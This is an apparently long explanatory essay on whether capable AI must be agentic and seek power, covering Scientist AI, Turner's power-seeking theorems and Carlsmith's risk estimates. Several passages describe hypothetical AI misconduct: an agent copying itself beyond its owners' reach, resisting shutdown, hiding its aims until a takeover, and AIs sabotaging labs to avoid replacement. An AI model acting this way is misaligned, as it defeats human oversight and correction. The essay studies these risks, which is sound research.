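Suppose a company wants a pill that slows Alzheimer's disease. It could give an agent the goal, a budget and an account with a contract laboratory. The agent reads the literature, picks a protein to target, designs some molecules and orders samples. If the best molecule poisons liver cells, the agent redesigns it, and if the protein turns out not to matter, it starts again with another. It might work for two years while its owners read monthly reports. A finance director who wanted to cancel the project would then be an obstacle to the agent's goal.

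With a Scientist AI, the company's researchers would supply the data and ask for explanations. The system might give equal odds to two theories of how the disease kills neurons. The researchers would then ask which experiment would best tell the theories apart. They would learn nothing from an experiment if both theories predicted the same result. If the theories predicted opposite results, the experiment would settle the question, and the researchers would gain one bit of information. The 2025 paper proposes training a generator to suggest experiments according to how much information they are likely to yield. The researchers then run the experiment, add the result to the data and ask again. They can also ask how likely a molecule is to harm patients. If the finance director cancels the project, the researchers stop asking questions.

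The second arrangement does the same intellectual work, but a person has to act in every round. If the project takes 500 rounds, an agent that needs an hour for each finishes in three weeks, while a team that needs a day for each takes well over a year. The gap would be much smaller in the later stages, because an agent can't make a clinical trial run faster than the disease being studied. In software or finance, where results come back in seconds, waiting for people could leave a company far behind its rivals. Non-agentic AI may therefore be competitive in some industries but not others.

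The people in the loop also have to think about the AI's suggestions. If they carry out every suggestion without reading it, the process is effectively automated, and their presence adds delay but little safety.

### Whether long projects require wanting

Yudkowsky and Soares use medical research to argue the opposite case in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, another page of their book's online supplement. They allow that a system with good intuitions might find some simple drug for Alzheimer's. To them, curing cancer seems more likely to require a deep understanding of human biology, and curing ageing more likely still. They think an AI that cured ageing would have to be persistent and strategic, working out what it needed to know and finding ways past each failure. They expect AI to become more driven as a natural result of companies pushing it towards harder problems.

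Soares describes this tenacity as wanting, in a purely behavioural sense. A system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. The argument is that a long-horizon task, one that takes a skilled person days, months or years and cannot be fully planned at the start, will present obstacles that no one foresaw. A system that turned to something else at each obstacle would not finish, so one that reliably finishes must keep returning to its target, and in this sense it wants to reach it.

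Asking a predictor for the whole plan in advance would not help, because a research programme with 20 experiments, each with three possible results, could unfold in about 3.5 billion ways. A person or a system has to look at the results and plan again.

This is nearly true by definition, and it shows that whatever cures ageing will have to steer, but it doesn't show that the AI has to do the steering. In the drug company, the researchers hold the goal, and the predictor could be used for malaria instead if they asked about that tomorrow. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves credit humanity's great achievements to tenacious individuals *and institutions*. A cancer institute can pursue a cure for 50 years while its entire staff changes, so the persistence need not come from any one mind in the project.

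Soares adds that training may leave an AI with a target nobody chose, as in the argument from squirrels, and that people who try to shut it down then become one more obstacle. The danger comes from this unchosen target, which an AI need not have to succeed at long tasks. A system that pursues whatever target its user gives it also wants things in the behavioural sense, but the user can change what it wants by changing the request. To take over, an AI would need an aim that people could not replace so easily.

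A stronger version of the worry applies even to a system that only answers questions. To produce a working design for a fusion power plant, a predictor would have to anticipate obstacles and find ways around them inside its own computation, much as an agent would. Such a search might develop an aim of its own and bias the answers to serve it. Bengio and colleagues take this seriously. They propose that the system state its reasoning in sentences whose probabilities people can check, but they admit that it could hold beliefs it never states. They again argue that a hidden planner would have to distort many safety judgements in a coordinated way, and that training does not reward it for doing so. This argument depends on the estimates of *C* and *R* being accurate.

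### A predictor in a loop

Even a predictor with no goals can become part of an agent if it is placed in a scaffold, which is software that runs a model in a loop with tools and memory. The scaffold uses the predictor to estimate which available action is most likely to achieve some goal, carries out that action, adds the result to the predictor's next input, and repeats the process. The predictor itself doesn't change, and the goal is specified in the scaffold, which may be a short and simple program.

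Instrumental convergence applies to this combination as much as to any other agent. Suppose the goal is to keep a website online for a year. The predictor estimates a 97 per cent chance of success if the program carries on as it is, and 98 per cent if it first copies itself to a server that its owners can't reach. A program that always chooses the option most likely to succeed will make the copy, even though the predictor has no goals and its estimates are honest.

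The designers of Scientist AI would add a guardrail to the loop. It would use the predictor to estimate the chance of harm as well as success, and block anything too risky. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor might estimate a 55 per cent chance that they would, and a 30 per cent chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the system would decline to answer. A guardrail could stop the website program in the same way if its designers had listed escape from human control as a harm. Scientist AI's designers also prefer a goal written in a scaffold, where auditors can read it, to one encoded in a model's parameters. But somebody who stole the predictor could write a scaffold without a guardrail. The 2025 paper accepts that no technical measure solves this and calls for laws and treaties as well.

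Bengio has since made an agent built from the honest predictor his next step after the guardrail. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he said that agents are what "the world is demanding and building". One obstacle is that a clever agent trained separately from its guardrail could find actions that the guardrail wrongly passes, much as people find prompts that get round a chatbot's safety training. Bengio proposes that the predictor estimate how reliable each of its judgements is, so that the system can reject proposals it can't judge reliably. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that agents are a direction of current research and that the published safety case does not cover them.

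This suggests that even the best-known advocate of non-agentic AI doesn't expect the world to rely on it alone, though it isn't evidence that such AI is impossible.

### How much goal-directedness is useful

An AI built as an agent need not be the most dangerous kind of agent. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that "goal-directed" covers a wide range of behaviour. The range runs from a thermostat, through a cleverer version that might also open and close the windows, to a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by rebuilding the house, buying research and founding a mining empire. Only a system near that extreme, which takes every effective opportunity to advance its goal, has a strong interest in controlling everything.

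Perfect maximising of this kind takes more computation than any physical system can do, so Grace calls all real goal-directed systems, including people, "pseudo-agents". She is most interested in weak pseudo-agents, which usually bring about a result but do not look for new ways to do it or try to make themselves more single-minded. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge set of rules for each situation, and nothing in the rules would lead it to think about improving itself. Similarly, an AI might run Walmart's business strategy by behaving like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without considering whether to manipulate everyone's brains.

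Buyers have reasons to want some goal-directedness, because an agent works out what needs doing to meet an objective, so a person doesn't have to work it out and ask for it, as they would with a non-agentic system. But an agent that pursued its goal by every available means would cause trouble for its owner, and employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company in ways nobody foresaw. Grace concludes that the most profitable level of goal-directedness is probably well short of maximising. She thinks it is probably still higher than is best for society, because other people will bear some of the harm.

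Soares's argument rules out a robot that only follows fixed rules, since it would get stuck as soon as a long project went wrong in a new way. Grace's argument requires something in between, which replans inventively but avoids some options. Good human managers show that people can combine the two. They find a new supplier when one goes bankrupt, but most of them do not sabotage competitors. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces the same combination in AI.

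The researcher Richard Ngo has suggested that a system could excel at science but be comparatively weak at gaining power. A brilliant biologist is not usually a brilliant politician, and developers could train AI much harder on protein chemistry than on persuasion. This would give people a useful period in which AI could do great science but could not win a struggle for control. The argument is less reassuring for AI that outperforms humans at *every* task, because such a system would also be better than us at politics.

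Drexler's limits on tasks also help by reducing how much power is useful to an agent and for how long, which makes a lasting takeover a poor fit for the task. As with Carlsmith's ten-minute coding job, an agent that has until Friday to send its ten best molecules has little use for control of the mining industry. An agent told to make absolutely certain that a drug is safe, however, could always find another check to run. Even a limited goal can still leave an agent with some incentive to resist shutdown, as in Russell's robot example. The limits would also offer less protection if a company strung thousands of short tasks together in pursuit of a goal that never ends.

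### What people are likely to build

The writer Gwern Branwen has argued that agents will outcompete tools in the market and learn better than they do. A tool that has to wait for a person to approve each step will lose business to an agent that does not. An agent can also choose what to try next and learn from the results, while a tool learns from whatever data people give it.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a system built around a non-agentic predictor need not be passive. The scaffold can search databases, run simulations and execute code under rules that people have checked, then give the results to the predictor as evidence for the question at hand. Later training runs can include records of what happened. This approach handles gathering information better than learning by doing, because they rule out training the predictor on the consequences of its own actions, which might be the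 Practice an agent learns most from. How much capability is lost as a result is unknown.

Money is a more immediate problem, since a design that is competitive in principle could still lose if nobody pays to train it at scale. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his method could reuse most of today's tools and the same raw data, with a new training objective and a new data format. Wiblin, who interviewed him, notes that training a full-scale system from scratch would still be expensive, and that LawZero has raised about $35 million. Critics fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter because the leading companies' models are improving so quickly and are so expensive to match.

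The evidence about what people choose is even less encouraging. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites an estimate that human-level AI would be worth around 10 quadrillion dollars today, and describes companies and countries racing to build agents for profit and military advantage. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that companies now sell autonomous agents widely, although some people had predicted that society would reject them until somebody found a credible way to make them safe.

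Drexler could still be right that leaders will want to keep the big decisions. A chief executive can insist on choosing the strategy while handing thousands of smaller jobs to agents. People seem to be giving up the execution of tasks well before they give up choosing the goals, which makes his arrangement possible but does not guarantee it.

Non-agentic AI may find its main use in checking agents. A company that would never give up its agents might well pay for a predictor that blocks the worst actions they propose, just as it pays for auditors. However, the 2025 paper requires such a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. Its supplier would therefore have to keep pace with the companies building the agents, which would take more money than LawZero has so far.

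## What the mathematical results on power-seeking show

Building non-agentic AI would offer little protection against takeover if great capability alone made a system an agent. Some AI safety researchers have used coherence arguments to suggest that it does. These arguments start from the observation that inconsistent preferences lead to avoidable losses.

Suppose Ann prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one she prefers. She starts with an apple. A trader gives her a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. Ann has an apple again but is three pence poorer, and her preferences would lead her to make the same trades again.

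In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for an agent with consistent preferences:

- it can compare any two options;
- its preferences never run in a circle, as Ann's do;
- if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B;
- if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.

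They proved that such an agent acts as if it assigned every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the option with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The agent would choose a guaranteed outcome with a utility of 6 over a coin toss between outcomes with utilities of 10 and 0, because the toss has an expected utility of only 5.

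A superintelligence would presumably not make mistakes that people could spot and exploit, so it should look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. The argument continues that if its utility function is even slightly wrong, instrumental convergence will lead it to gather resources and resist being switched off.

### The twitching robot

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function. Imagine a robot whose motors run on a random number generator, so that all it does is twitch. Now define a utility function that gives one point whenever the robot makes exactly the twitch it does in fact make, and nothing otherwise:

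*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 if it does not

The robot maximises this function perfectly. It won't defend itself or gather spare parts, because if it breaks down, we can say its utility function favoured breaking down at that moment. Even Ann's choices can be called consistent if she wants an afternoon of swapping fruit, since three pence is a fair price for that.

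So we learn almost nothing about a system from the fact that we can describe it as an expected-utility maximiser. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but suggests restoring the link between coherence and goals by calling a system goal-directed when treating it as a maximiser is the shortest way to predict it. The robot's utility function is as long as the list of its twitches, so it doesn't help predict them. By contrast, "it is trying to win" is a very short summary of what a chess engine does.

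The worry about maximisers concerns simple goals about the state of the world, such as having as many paperclips in it as possible. A small mistake in such a goal could be disastrous. If the utility function is instead defined over whole histories, a small mistake might only assign too high a value to one history in which you stub your toe.

This reply is sensible, but it needs a reason to expect AI systems to have simple goals about the world, and the axioms don't provide one. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace argues that coherence still pushes systems toward such goals. This only applies to systems that already care somewhat about outcomes. They do worse by their own standards when their preferences conflict, so they have a reason to make those preferences consistent. The twitching robot doesn't care about outcomes, so it has no such reason.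 Training may also make an AI's preferences more consistent, since developers who score it on its results will give lower scores to strategies that undo their own progress.

Shah expected people to build goal-directed agents, but he denied that a theorem about consistent preferences could show this. The case for expecting such agents therefore rests on evidence about what developers want and what training produces.

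### What Turner and colleagues proved

Once a system has a goal, a different kind of mathematics is relevant to whether it would seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to clarify the dispute between researchers who expect intelligent agents to seek power and those, such as LeCun and Zador, who think this expectation projects human instincts onto machines.

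The mathematical results use Markov decision processes, like the one in Russell's coffee example. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. In the video game Pac-Man, it would include the positions of the player, the ghosts and the remaining dots. A *reward function* gives each state a number. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. An *optimal policy* collects the largest possible total after discounting. As γ approaches 1, the agent gives later rewards more weight, and in the limit it maximises its average reward over the long run.

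Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, and E means the average over reward functions. The fraction at the front keeps power from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Money increases a person's power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and handcuffs reduce it.

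Turner and colleagues compare states by the futures available from each. If one state's possible futures include a copy of another's, with only the names of the states changed, the first state offers at least as many options. They prove that the first state also has at least as much power for most reward functions and that, under some further conditions, heading for it is optimal for most reward functions.

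"Most" has an unusual meaning here. If you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the choice with more options as favour the other choice.

Agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid ending up in any single final state. Mathematical models of these agents often represent being switched off as such a state. In Pac-Man, a player who meets a ghost is stuck forever on one "game over" screen, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of different long-run patterns of play. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's real score.

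### A case with four end states

A small example shows where the result comes from. An agent stands in front of two doors. One leads to "off", where it stays forever. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, where the agent must choose one room and stay there forever. There is no discounting, so only the final state matters.

Suppose that each of the four end states gets its reward independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible. Each state then has a one in four chance of being the best. The agent should switch off only if "off" is the best of the four, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. With *n* rooms instead of three:

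P(staying on is optimal) = *n* / (*n* + 1)

That is 90 per cent for nine rooms and 99 per cent for 99 rooms.

Shuffling the rewards gives the same answer. Rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 can be distributed among the four end states in 24 ways, and "off" gets the 10 in only six of them. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on. If each reward is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the power of "off" is 1/2, and the power of the corridor is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

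The agent has no dislike of being off. Staying on usually wins because there are three rooms and only one "off".

The result depends on the assumptions. Suppose the agent must spend one step in the corridor, which has its own random reward, and that every reward is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that staying on is optimal is now 1/2 + γ/4. An agent that cares only about the next step is as likely to prefer "off" as not, and one with γ at 0.5 has a 62.5 per cent chance of preferring to stay on. The chance approaches 3/4 only as the agent becomes very patient, which fits Carlsmith's point that power is useful mainly to agents with long-term aims.

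If the three rooms instead all have the same reward for the agent, they amount to a single alternative, and the probability falls to 1/2.

Developers could also reward the agent for finishing its work and stopping. If we return to the undiscounted case and add a bonus *b*, between 0 and 1, to the reward for "off", the probability that staying on is optimal becomes:

3/4 − *b* + *b*⁴/4

In the model, a bonus of 0.5 cuts it to about 27 per cent, and a bonus of 1 cuts it to zero. But a real system may not learn the goal that its developers reward, and Boudry's rule against resisting shutdown has the same difficulty. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that penalising power-seeking whenever people notice it could reward a system for seeking power discreetly.

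Even if power is defined as the ability to reach goals, it is not true by definition that an optimal agent seeks power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which the action that leads to more power is not more likely to be optimal. An action can do much better than the alternative for some goals, which raises its average across goals, and still be the best choice for fewer of them.

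### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Turner and colleagues' theorems cover only optimal policies in environments with a finite number of states, and they acknowledged that even superhuman systems are rarely optimal. They expected the main conclusions to hold more widely. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to agents that are merely *retargetable*, meaning that they end up somewhere different when their rewards or other settings are changed.

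Optimality matters little in the example with four end states. An agent might pick the best end state nine times out of ten and otherwise choose at random, or it might always pick the second best. As long as its choice depends only on the rewards and not on which state is called "off", it still ends up in one of the rooms three quarters of the time, because every state is equally likely to have any given rank.

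The result is therefore very general. Oddly, an agent that always chose the *worst* available outcome would stay on just as often as a perfect maximiser. The tendency arises because an agent can reach more outcomes by staying on than by shutting down, and it doesn't require anything we would normally call a drive.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar added training to the analysis. Training rules out goals that don't fit the rewards a system received, but many goals usually remain. Krakovna and Kramar assumed that the system learns one of these goals and then meets a new situation in which it can avoid being shut down. Because the training rewards don't determine how much the system values the new states, the counting argument still applies to those states. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, the system is likely to avoid shutdown.

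These theorems all assume an agent with a goal, or at least a system steered towards some outcomes rather than others. They don't show that a highly capable system must be an agent. Bengio's Scientist AI, for example, assigns no rewards to states of the world, so there are no rewards to shuffle.

### How strong the bias is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent would have desires, and that we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow then looks for choices that the agent is more likely than chance to make. If the agent has *n* options, a bias towards one means only that the agent chooses it with a probability above 1/*n*.

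Gallow finds three such biases. Sia tends to prefer choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her current desires, and choices that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

The biases can be small. Suppose Sia has three options, one with a certain result and two that each depend on a coin toss. If how strongly she desires each possible result is drawn independently from the same bell curve, the certain option is best about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent without any bias.

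Like Carlsmith, Gallow stresses that power can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting it. Most of us don't try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and would probably fail. If the only goal of Sia, Gallow's hypothetical AI, is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to accumulate resources would delay the milk.

Gallow proves that in a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. This is consistent with the example of the four end states, where "off" and any one room are equally likely to have the higher reward, yet the agent usually stays on because it can then choose among three rooms. Whether Sia would gather resources depends on whether most of the best plans *begin* with gathering them. That could be true even if every complete plan is equally likely to be the best, so comparing one complete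 plan with another isn't enough.

Random desires are also an odd model of a real goal. On Gallow's assumptions, knowing how much Sia likes a world with a thousand paperclips would not help us predict how much she would like one with 1,001. This is a problem for both sides, since the figure of 3/4 for the four end states also assumes that desires for different outcomes are independent in this way. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sensibly conclude that both sides should pay more attention to the goals that AI systems are actually likely to develop.

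Tarsney's 2025 work narrowed the claims further. He found that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer unless we know something about its goals. He thinks the idea that agents will seek power predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-total power, so it is more useful for extreme cases than for today's systems.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This seems right about what rationality strictly requires. But an agent that judges every action by its expected effect on its present goal, as Russell's robot does, would still usually count a change of goal as a loss.

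### From keeping options open to taking control

Even a strong tendency to keep options open would fall far short of a takeover. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that the argument for catastrophe needs three increasingly strong claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would actually pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Very few people want to rule the world. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

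An agent that wants to save the whales would also seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense, but it wouldn't have to take any from us. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. They don't prove this, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others.

Thorstad also shows that the conclusion depends heavily on how the model represents being switched off. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. In each state, the agent runs a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had nine states, an agent with random rewards in the three-room example would enter it three times out of four. The reasoning that made shutdown unattractive would then imply that we could make AI safe by telling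 it about Dreamland.

A sophisticated agent would probably see little difference between one kind of sheep-counting and another, and would treat Dreamland much like being switched off. If so, the number of states in a diagram is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument against "off" relied on that number too. A defender could plausibly reply that the real world offers more ways of being on than of being off, but this depends on a judgement about which differences an agent would care about, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

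Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most shuffles would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to commit a crime than before. His upbringing made some values much more likely than others, and he expects training to do the same for AI.

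As evidence, Thorstad gave the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and explained why that would be wrong. A good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a much more capable agent would do with real laboratories, but it does show that a system trained on human text need not interpret a badly worded goal in the literal way that agents in many older thought experiments do.

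Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They accept that some reward functions are more likely than others and that developers usually try to specify good ones, but they think it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem gives some support to that worry, since training can leave undetermined what a system values in new situations. How much it leaves undetermined depends on how well training generalises, which we can only learn from experiments.

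### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

Bostrom expects agents with many different goals to seek some of the same means, including self-improvement. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, argues that whatever you want, you can probably get more of it by becoming smarter.

The legal scholar Peter Salib disagrees. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that a more capable successor would threaten an AI for the same reasons that a more capable AI threatens us. Suppose developers train a system to make paperclips, and it comes to value bending metal into paperclip shapes. It then trains an improved version using the same rewards. The new version discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips, but it diverts metal from bending and may destroy anything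 that gets in its way, so the first system would have done better, by its own values, not to build it.

Copying the original reward function doesn't solve the problem, because the successor may learn different goals from the same rewards. To pass on its own goals, the first system would have to find them among its billions of parameters, and human researchers face much the same difficulty when they try to identify a model's goals.

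Whether an AI would hold back therefore depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning its successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six possible orders. He thinks recognising the danger would probably come first, since most people can understand it, and alignment last, since nobody has managed it. In that case, an AI of roughly human ability would refuse to improve itself until it had solved alignment, which would give people time to solve it too. If alignment came before self-improvement, an AI could improve itself without putting its goals at risk, but this would also mean that alignment was fairly easy, which would be good news for people too.

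The argument applies most strongly to an AI that trains an entirely new mind. Salib concedes that running the same system on faster hardware would be less risky for it, though he thinks a large increase in speed alone might change its priorities. An AI could also make exact copies of itself, but if its goal is to make paperclips itself, each copy is a competitor. A goal such as "as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them" would remove that conflict.

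A bigger gap is that developers can build more capable systems whether or not the existing ones approve. Salib predicted a plateau at around human ability only if AI systems had a say in whether development continued, and so far people have made that decision. He suggests that AI systems might cooperate to slow human research, for example by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. They would have a further motive, since companies tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Salib presents such cooperation as a way AI might save us from superintelligence, but systems that sabotaged laboratories to prevent their own replacement would already be working against human control.

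## What loss-of-control scenarios assume, and the odds people give them

To estimate the probability of a takeover, people have to describe how it could happen and judge how likely each step is, because the theorems about power-seeking don't give a probability. Most of these scenarios start with an agent, so it is easy to miss that agency is an assumption.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith makes the assumption openly, in a definition. The 2021 report is about AI systems with three properties:

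- advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy;
- agentic planning: they make and carry out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world;
- strategic awareness: their model is good enough to work out what they would gain from more computing power, say, or from stopping people who want to switch them off.

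Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is not one, because it models only the Go board. A language model that writes a superb business plan on request is not one either, unless it writes the plan to advance some objective of its own. Without such an objective, the model could outperform every human strategist and Carlsmith's argument still wouldn't apply to it.

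Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them. | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% |
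| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total. | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives the chance that all the premises are true:

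0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

That is about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. Part of the doubt was about whether anyone could build APS systems in time. If we take that as given, the first figure becomes 1 and drops out:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.08

If the incentives are also assumed, the probability is about 10 per cent. On these figures, a world that could build superhuman strategic agents and had strong reasons to do so would still have about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe by 2070.

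The numbers are now mainly of historical interest. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises. If the 65 per cent had stayed the same, the risk would be more than 15 per cent once APS systems are possible. The division into premises is still useful, because two people who disagree about the total can use it to find the premise on which they differ.

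The second premise contains the case for expecting agency. Carlsmith gave it a 20 per cent chance of being false, mainly because agentic planning may prove less useful than it looks. Collections of specialised systems might do the tasks instead, much as Drexler proposes. Carlsmith was also wary of the intuition that a given task "of course" requires an agent.

The fourth and fifth premises depend heavily on how people respond. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, and Carlsmith expected smaller failures before that point to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. Countries like the United States cut back nuclear power after accidents, and scientists have refrained from cloning humans for ethical reasons. But a company that pays for safety may fall behind one that doesn't, and a system with long-term aims may behave well until getting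 caught would have few consequences for it.

Multiplying the probabilities of premises can also mislead. Ten steps that are each 90 per cent likely give a total of only 35 per cent, so an author can lower the answer by adding steps. The calculation also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises were false, so Carlsmith treated the 5 per cent as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two. Using low and high values for each premise gave totals from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent.

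### Sudden takeovers

Bostrom's best-known scenario, in *Superintelligence*, requires one system to get far ahead of everyone else, which Carlsmith's argument does not. In Bostrom's scenario, an AI becomes good at AI research and improves itself until it is far better than people at strategy, hacking and persuasion. It hides its aims while it prepares, and acts openly only when resistance would be useless. *Superintelligence* also explains why people might die even if the AI were not hostile to them. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Bostrom points out that human bodies contain useful atoms and that we depend on many other resources the AI could use.

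Every stage of this scenario requires agency. A system with no aims has no reason to improve itself, to hide or to attack. The scenario also needs the improvement to happen so fast that neither governments nor rival systems can catch up. (If Salib is right that an AI would fear its own successor, the scenario could stall at the second stage.)

*AI 2027*, a detailed story published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, explains where the agency comes from. A fictional American company builds AI agents to speed up its own research, and they soon do nearly all of it. One generation of agents is misaligned and starts to design its successor to be loyal to itself instead of to the company. Staff find evidence of this while a Chinese rival is only months behind, and the company has to decide whether to slow down.

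The story then has two endings. If the company races on, its AI gains the trust of the government and the army, waits until robots can do the work people used to do, and then kills nearly everyone. If the company slows down, it goes back to models whose reasoning people can read and builds a superintelligence that stays under human control. Kokotajlo's team wrote the disastrous ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

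AI becomes far better than people at everything in both endings, but takes over in only one. So even in a scenario by people who are very worried about takeover, superiority alone is not enough for AI to take over. We can't learn from the scenario how likely either ending is. A detailed story shows that its events fit together, but each added detail is one more thing that has to happen, which makes the whole story less likely than a vaguer one.

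### Capability, propensity and setting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, AI would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the report with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries.

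Their list of capabilities includes agency, meaning the ability to act autonomously, make and carry out plans, and reach long-term goals despite obstacles. It also includes deception, persuasion, evading oversight and self-copying. A system that outperformed humans at every task, including long projects, would have most of these abilities but might not meet the other two conditions.

Misalignment is the more common worry, but the harmful propensity can also come from people. Bengio and colleagues consider people who deliberately direct an AI to escape control. Some might do this out of malice, and others because they believe AI ought to be free, perhaps after growing attached to a chatbot. An AI whose only aim is to obey its user could then work against everyone else.

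An AI's deployment setting includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it is allowed to do. Access to a cloud-computing platform, for instance, would give an AI ways to copy itself. Companies choose these settings, often under pressure from competitors that give their own systems more freedom.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. That judgement has dated quickly. Their report gave reason to expect this, since the length of task that agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. Their three conditions do not depend on that judgement.

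They apply these conditions only to active loss of control. Passive loss of control, in which people hand over too many decisions to AI, does not require a harmful propensity.

### Losing influence without a power-seeking machine

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen. Economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is less visible, that these institutions cannot work without people.

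You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because you earn enough to pay for it. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending now makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers, so both harm themselves if they neglect people too badly.

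Suppose AI does nearly every job better and more cheaply. A firm that keeps human managers makes slower and worse decisions than its rivals, so it replaces them or goes out of business. Young people stop training for work that machines will soon take over, which makes society more dependent on the machines. As wages shrink, the state comes to depend on taxes from AI companies and has less reason to care what its citizens think. Those companies can also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder to stop.

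Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich but direct less and less of what happens. If an economy grew twentyfold while people's share of its income fell from nearly all to a tenth, they would be about twice as rich as before but would not control the other nine tenths of the income. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs. This could happen to the same people if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy fivefold.

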